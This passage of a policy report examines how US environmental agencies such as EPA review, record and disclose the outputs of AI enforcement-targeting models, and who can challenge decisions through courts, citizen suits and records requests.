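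The EDPS recommends reviewing samples when an agency can't check everything, but it warns that errors outside the sample go uncorrected and that harm may occur before the audit. It also suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. An agency that does this should still choose some cases at random, because it may be wrong about where the risk is.

The audit should also include some fields that scored 0.5 or less and so never reached Wisconsin's reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the related point that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

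### A review procedure for manure on snow

Suppose Wisconsin repeated its trial with these measures and again received 533 flags. The department would first define the reviewer's task. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) provides a template that covers the purpose, goals and risks of the oversight. The purpose would be to remove images of hedges, stubble and other dark shapes without dismissing manure. The main risk would be that the reviewer dismisses real cases and no one notices. Regional specialists would decide separately whether the manure was lawful.

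Staff would mix the 533 flags with 100 images of fields that the model had not flagged and 50 images with known answers from the 2023 trial. Half of the 50 would show manure that specialists had confirmed, and half would show other identified objects, such as the solar panels. At five minutes each, the 683 images would take one reviewer about 57 hours over the two months. A second reviewer would separately judge a random fifth of them, which would take another 11 hours and show how often the two reviewers disagree.

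The reviewer would see the winter image beside a summer one and record a judgement before seeing the model's score and how often similar scores had been right. Specialists would visit the accepted fields and 40 randomly chosen dismissed ones. They would have to go within a day or two, before new snow covered the evidence.

The department would keep this record for each case:

| Step | What the department records |
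|---|---|
| Flag | Date and source of the image, location, model version, score, and the threshold in force |
| First judgement | Reviewer's name, start and finish times, the answer (manure, not manure or unsure), and the evidence they opened |
| Final judgement | The answer after seeing the score, whether it changed, and a sentence of reasons that names the evidence |
| Second judgement, if any | The same details, and how the two reviewers resolved a disagreement |
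| Field check | Who visited or phoned, when, and whether there was manure |
| Legal finding | Whose manure it was, when they spread it, which rule or exception applied, and who decided |
| Quality check | Whether the image was an inserted case, an unflagged field or a random audit, and the result |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain like this one, from the source data to the effects of a decision. The quality check has to stay hidden from reviewers until they have finished, or they would know which images were tests.

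*Beyond accuracy* also recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The department could record which manager set the threshold and the time allowed per image, and require that manager to investigate if a reviewer accepts more than 5 of the 25 known wrong flags. The EDPS advises organisations to look for causes in workload, training and system design before blaming the person who missed the error. The manager might find that the summer images were out of date, or that the reviewer had been checking 30 images an hour instead of 12.

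## Who can question the decision afterwards

A case record that names the reviewer and the manager who set the threshold helps outsiders only if they can get it and take it to someone who can change the decision. In the United States, a company that EPA fines has several ways to do this, but the neighbours of a plant that nobody inspected have very few. The public depends mostly on what the agency chooses to publish.

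### The company

Suppose a model ranks our food plant near the top of the inspection list, an inspector finds too much ammonia in its wastewater, and EPA files a complaint. The company receives the inspection report and can cross-examine the inspector at a hearing. But it may never learn that a model chose the plant or who accepted the flag at desk review.

The Administrative Conference of the United States is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) recommends that when agencies notify a company of an action, they say whether an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for it. It also recommends that agencies set up an effective way to complain about such tools. Agencies don't have to follow this advice.

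If the company asks for its score, EPA can probably refuse. Under EPA's hearing rules, both sides exchange the documents they plan to use. A company that wants more must show, among other things, that the material is significant evidence on a disputed fact. The score seldom meets that test, because the ammonia was over the limit whatever the model predicted. The company can still file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal law on access to government records. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) says this may not be the most efficient route and suggests that agencies consider pausing a case while a party waits for records.

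The company is usually harmed little by not seeing the score, because EPA still has to prove the violation with other evidence. Similarly, the landlord whom EPA accuses because AI misread a date needs the scanned document more than the model, and EPA would have to rely on that document to prove its case.

In theory, the company can also question why EPA chose to inspect it. If a plant refuses to let inspectors in, EPA generally needs a warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about workplace inspections, an agency can get one by showing that it has specific evidence of a violation or that it picked the site under a neutral plan. A judge could then ask how the model ranks sites. But the judge normally hears only the agency's side at that stage, and few companies would want the attention that a refusal brings.

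### The neighbours

Suppose the model ranks the plant low, nobody inspects it, and people downstream find dead fish. They can look up the plant's past inspections and reported violations in EPA's online compliance database, and they can report the fish to EPA or the state. They can't see the score. They also can't find out who decided against an inspection, because there may be no such decision on file. If the agency does nothing, they might ask a court to make it act.

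A court would probably refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs that it had never approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the prisoners sued. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review such decisions.

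The Court reasoned that an agency is better placed than a judge to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether the agency would win and whether its staff have more urgent work. It also noted that an agency isn't using its power to coerce anyone when it does nothing. When it does act, the action gives a court something definite to review.

The first reason doesn't fit a low score well. If the food plant ranks 7,000th out of 10,000, nobody has weighed anything about it. An official decided how many sites to visit, and the plant ranked too low to be one of them. But the other reasons still apply, and a judge would probably treat the missing inspection as an ordinary result of having too few inspectors.

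The presumption has exceptions, and a court can intervene if a statute limits the agency's choice. The federal hazardous waste law, for example, calls for inspections at least every two years at facilities that need a permit to treat, store or dispose of such waste. Neighbours would have a basis for suing if EPA skipped one of these facilities because of a low score, but not if it skipped a large generator of the waste, because the target of inspecting a fifth of those each year is only EPA policy.

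The Court also left open what should happen if an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abandons its legal duties. Neighbours could argue that a fixed cut-off score is a general policy, and some appeals courts have been more willing to review such policies than single refusals to enforce. But an agency that visits the top 200 sites is still enforcing the law, so the cut-off would hardly count as extreme. The neighbours would also need *standing*, meaning an injury of their own that the court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that two states lacked standing to challenge federal priorities for arresting immigrants.

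### Suing the polluter instead

Citizen suits avoid this problem because the neighbours sue the polluter, not the agency. Under the Clean Water Act, they must first give the plant, EPA and the state 60 days' notice. They can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the plant in court, or if the violations are entirely in the past. If they win, the court can order the plant to comply, pay penalties to the US Treasury and cover the neighbours' legal costs.

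This works fairly well against the food plant. The plant has to report its discharges, and the reports are public, so the neighbours can compare them with the permit and use the plant's own figures as evidence, regardless of the model's score.

Citizen suits work much less well against an electroplating workshop with leaking drums in a back room. The workshop files no monthly report that would reveal the drums, and the neighbours have no right to go in and look. EPA's ranking tool is for hazardous waste, so citizen suits are weakest where a low score from the tool matters most. A successful suit also doesn't oblige EPA to explain the score or correct the model.

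Neighbours need information before they can sue, and some of it is getting harder to obtain. A 2023 rule let EPA speed up records requests when there was a pressing need to inform a community that might be suffering disproportionate harm (EPA, 2024). In July 2026, the agency was preparing to rescind the rule, Bogardus (2026) reported in *Trump EPA to toss environmental justice FOIA rule*. A month later, Mulkey (2026) reported in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that this year's data lacked the cancer risk estimates that communities had used for decades to hold polluters accountable. Without those estimates, residents have a harder time arguing that a plant with a low score deserves a visit.

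### The public and EPA's impact assessments

Anyone can read EPA's AI inventory, and EPA keeps the 2023 and 2024 versions online, so outsiders can see how its list of tools has changed. But OMB doesn't ask agencies to report how often reviewers reject a tool's output, so anyone who wants that information has to request the records.

On 5 March 2026, PEER, which supports government environmental staff, and its lawyers at the Free Information Group requested information about EPA's use of AI. One request concerned AI in chemical assessments, including the screening tools used on seven chemicals. In others, they asked whether EPA was using AI to monitor its employees' messages (PEER, 2026).

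PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) describes EPA's answer to the chemicals request. The only relevant records the agency found were the 2025 inventory, which was already public, and its "Final Impact assessments for high-impact EPA AI tools", which M-25-21 requires. EPA withheld the assessments as deliberative. It said it had no records in 13 other categories, which covered its general rules for AI and its use of the technology. The two groups announced an appeal on 15 September.

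The request was about chemicals, but the withheld documents probably concern enforcement, because EPA's two high-impact tools are the ones for hazardous waste and lead paint. The 13 empty categories are harder to interpret. EPA has published a compliance plan for its AI, so it has some general rules, and it may have read the request narrowly.

EPA has a real legal argument for withholding the assessments. To encourage candour, FOIA lets agencies withhold internal documents that staff wrote while weighing a decision. An employee who expects a polluter's lawyers to read every doubt about a model may write fewer doubts down. SEJ's *EPA Wins Appeal Over Release of Pesticide Policymaking Records* reports that a divided federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted similar reasoning when it let EPA withhold staff messages about communicating its policies. EPA could make this argument even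 about an assessment called "final". The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the test is whether the agency treats a document as its settled position, and EPA could say that an assessment only informs a later decision to use the tool.

Administrations of both parties have used this argument. In 2022, under President Biden, EPA withheld another "Final Report", this one required by an executive order, "to protect pre-decisional and deliberative discussions". The quotation comes from an appeal by America First Legal (2022), a conservative legal group.

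The case for withholding an assessment as deliberative is weaker for some parts than for others. FOIA requires agencies to release factual material that they can reasonably separate from the rest, and test results are mostly factual. Under M-25-21, an assessment also ends with a named official accepting the risk, which looks much more like a decision than a discussion. The Second Circuit's 2020 decision in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* also helps requesters. EPA had withheld part of OMEGA, a program it used to analyse car emission standards. A district court agreed that this part was deliberative, but the Second Circuit reversed because the program was an analytical tool and releasing it would not expose the staff's deliberations.

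No decision on the September appeal appears to be public as of early December 2026, although FOIA normally gives an agency 20 working days to decide an appeal. EPA's own lawyers decide it, and the requesters can then go to court.

Winning an appeal over a records request doesn't guarantee any documents. In March 2025, PEER asked for records about the removal of EPA's public staff directory, which outsiders could use to find the agency's employees. In September, the agency's lawyers granted PEER's appeal, finding that it had described the records well enough for a search (EPA, 2025). PEER sued in February 2026, nearly eleven months after its request, and its complaint says it had still received nothing (PEER, 2026).

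Older records may not stay available that long. Santarsiero (2026), in *The EPA is quietly killing its web archive*, reported in October that tens of thousands of documents, including some on contamination, were due to disappear from the EPA's website.

### Keeping the model secret from polluters

According to PEER, EPA justified its secrecy by the need for candour, but agencies have another reason for it. A company that knows how a targeting model works may be able to lower its score without polluting less. If shipping more than five tons of waste raises a site's score, for instance, the owner might leave the waste in the yard, which could be more dangerous. ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) accepts that preventing this kind of gaming can justify telling the public less about AI in enforcement than in other areas.

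The risk of disclosing how a model works depends on what information it uses. A site can change its shipping habits or where it keeps its waste, but not its past violations, and it can only reduce the number recorded in future by breaking the rules less often or hiding violations better. Disclosure is therefore less risky for a model that relies mostly on past violations than for one that relies on shipping habits.

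ACUS also commissioned a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), which doesn't necessarily represent ACUS's views. Karanicolas points out that even if an agency publishes nothing about its model, contractors or staff who know how it works could sell that knowledge. Programmers can make a model harder to game by adding randomness or changing it periodically, but this also makes it harder to explain. Private developers' trade secrets are another obstacle to explaining a model, although governments can demand openness in the contract when they buy a tool.

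Karanicolas recommends withholding information only if disclosure would clearly harm enforcement and the harm outweighs the public interest. That leaves a lot that agencies could publish:

| Information | What outsiders could check | Could a polluter use it to avoid inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact clues, their weights and the current cut-off | How the model produces each score | Yes |
| What the model predicts | Whether it looks for many violators or the worst pollution | Hardly |
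| Share of visits to high-ranked sites that find severe violations | Precision | No |
| Results of random visits to low-ranked sites | How many violators the model misses | Hardly, if the visits continue |
| Override rate, with results from cases with known answers | Whether reviewers catch mistakes | No |
| Number of cases per reviewer per day | Whether reviewers have enough time | No |

A plant owner who learns that inspectors find severe violations on 40 percent of visits to high-ranked sites still doesn't know how to get the plant off the list. Publishing the results for low-ranked sites is slightly riskier because their owners may conclude that nobody is watching, but they can already see that inspectors rarely come.

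Karanicolas believes that public consultation requires, at a minimum, publishing risk assessments. ACUS itself recommends that agencies list their enforcement tools online and describe the data behind them, but not that they publish assessments or error rates. An agency could follow the recommendation completely and still withhold what PEER requested.

Karanicolas also suggests consulting the residents of an area when an enforcement decision concerns pollution there, and reviewing a tool's risk assessment after a certain number of successful appeals. Consultation would help residents more, since they aren't the ones appealing. People affected by a system sometimes notice mistakes before its operators do. When Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate home care, patients recognised that the results were wrong while officials insisted that the system was working as intended. Residents who smell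 a plant every evening may know something that the plant's risk score doesn't reflect.

### Who gets the blame

Even when information comes out, the blame may fall on the inspector or permit writer closest to the software instead of the people with the most control over it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

Elish's examples include two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel showed only that a signal had been sent to close a valve, which had in fact stuck open. The operators misread the situation, made it worse, and received much of the blame. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots lost control, and all 228 people on board died. Accounts of the crash emphasised the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice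 at flying by hand at that altitude.

The argument applies only partly to environmental inspectors. An inspector decides where to look in the plant, takes the samples and writes the report. If the inspector mixes up two samples and EPA accuses an innocent company, the inspector deserves some of the blame. But if a plant that ranked 7,000th poisons a river and a newspaper asks why the local inspector never went there, the inspector was following a list. The people who chose the model's target and the number of inspectors had far more control over which plants were inspected.

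Permit writers are at greater risk of unfair blame because they sign documents they may not have written. Suppose the food plant's permit omits the warm water it discharges, and fish die. If the permit writer had the plant's data and two days to read it, blaming the writer is fair. If a manager allowed only half an hour to check an AI draft, the manager is more responsible than the writer, even though the writer signed it. It is also unfair to hold writers responsible for the assumptions of a model they must use, as Dutch officials had to use AERIUS.

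Elish's argument rests on case histories, so it can't show how often this happens. In the US, people who challenge an EPA decision normally sue the agency or its head, not the permit writer, so the writer is more likely to face a reprimand or a damaged career than a lawsuit. The larger problem is that if an agency disciplines the writer and leaves the half-hour limit in place, the next writer will probably make the same mistake.

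The developer may escape blame altogether. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, consider software that learns by trial and error to recommend fishing quotas. If officials follow its advice and the fish stock collapses, anyone suing the developer for negligence would have to show that the harm was foreseeable. That is already difficult in environmental cases, and even harder when nobody can explain why the software recommended a quota. Even if officials have the final say, the developer has helped define the problem, for example by deciding whether the software accounts for one species or the whole ecosystem. Such systems were mostly proposals when Chapman and colleagues wrote, but a company that builds a targeting model has similar influence.

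### Whether software makes agencies easier to question

The alternative to software is often an experienced employee's hunch, which may leave no record. If EPA staff pass over a plant because they trust its manager, people outside the agency are unlikely to find out. If a model gives the plant a low score, the agency can save the score, the data and the version of the model. An auditor could then correct an error in the data and rerun the model to see whether the plant would have been selected, which can't be done reliably with a person's judgment.

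Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues more broadly that AI could make government more capable and easier to understand. Caputo thinks the existing process already hides a lot behind paperwork. When EPA last revised its limit for fine particles in the air, it spent three years changing one number, dealt with 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation. AI could help judges and the public find the important assumptions in records of that size.

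Caputo proposes three legal changes. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards, instead of on the agency's expertise. One audit could cover many decisions, so oversight would not have to grow as fast as the number of cases.

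The dossier is a good idea and would include much of the information that outsiders now struggle to get. An audit is less helpful to someone with a single complaint, since a model that is right about most plants may still be wrong about the one upstream of that person. Software also doesn't automatically keep useful records. In New South Wales, the system for collecting fines recorded every approval but not whether the officer had considered the case.

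Caputo would add the dossier to the administrative record, the file that a court examines when it reviews an agency's decision. A more serious difficulty is that, under *Heckler*, a court will usually not review a decision to leave a plant uninspected, so a judge would rarely see the dossier in such a case. The plant's neighbours would benefit only if the agency had to publish the dossier, or if Congress gave them a right to challenge the ranking.
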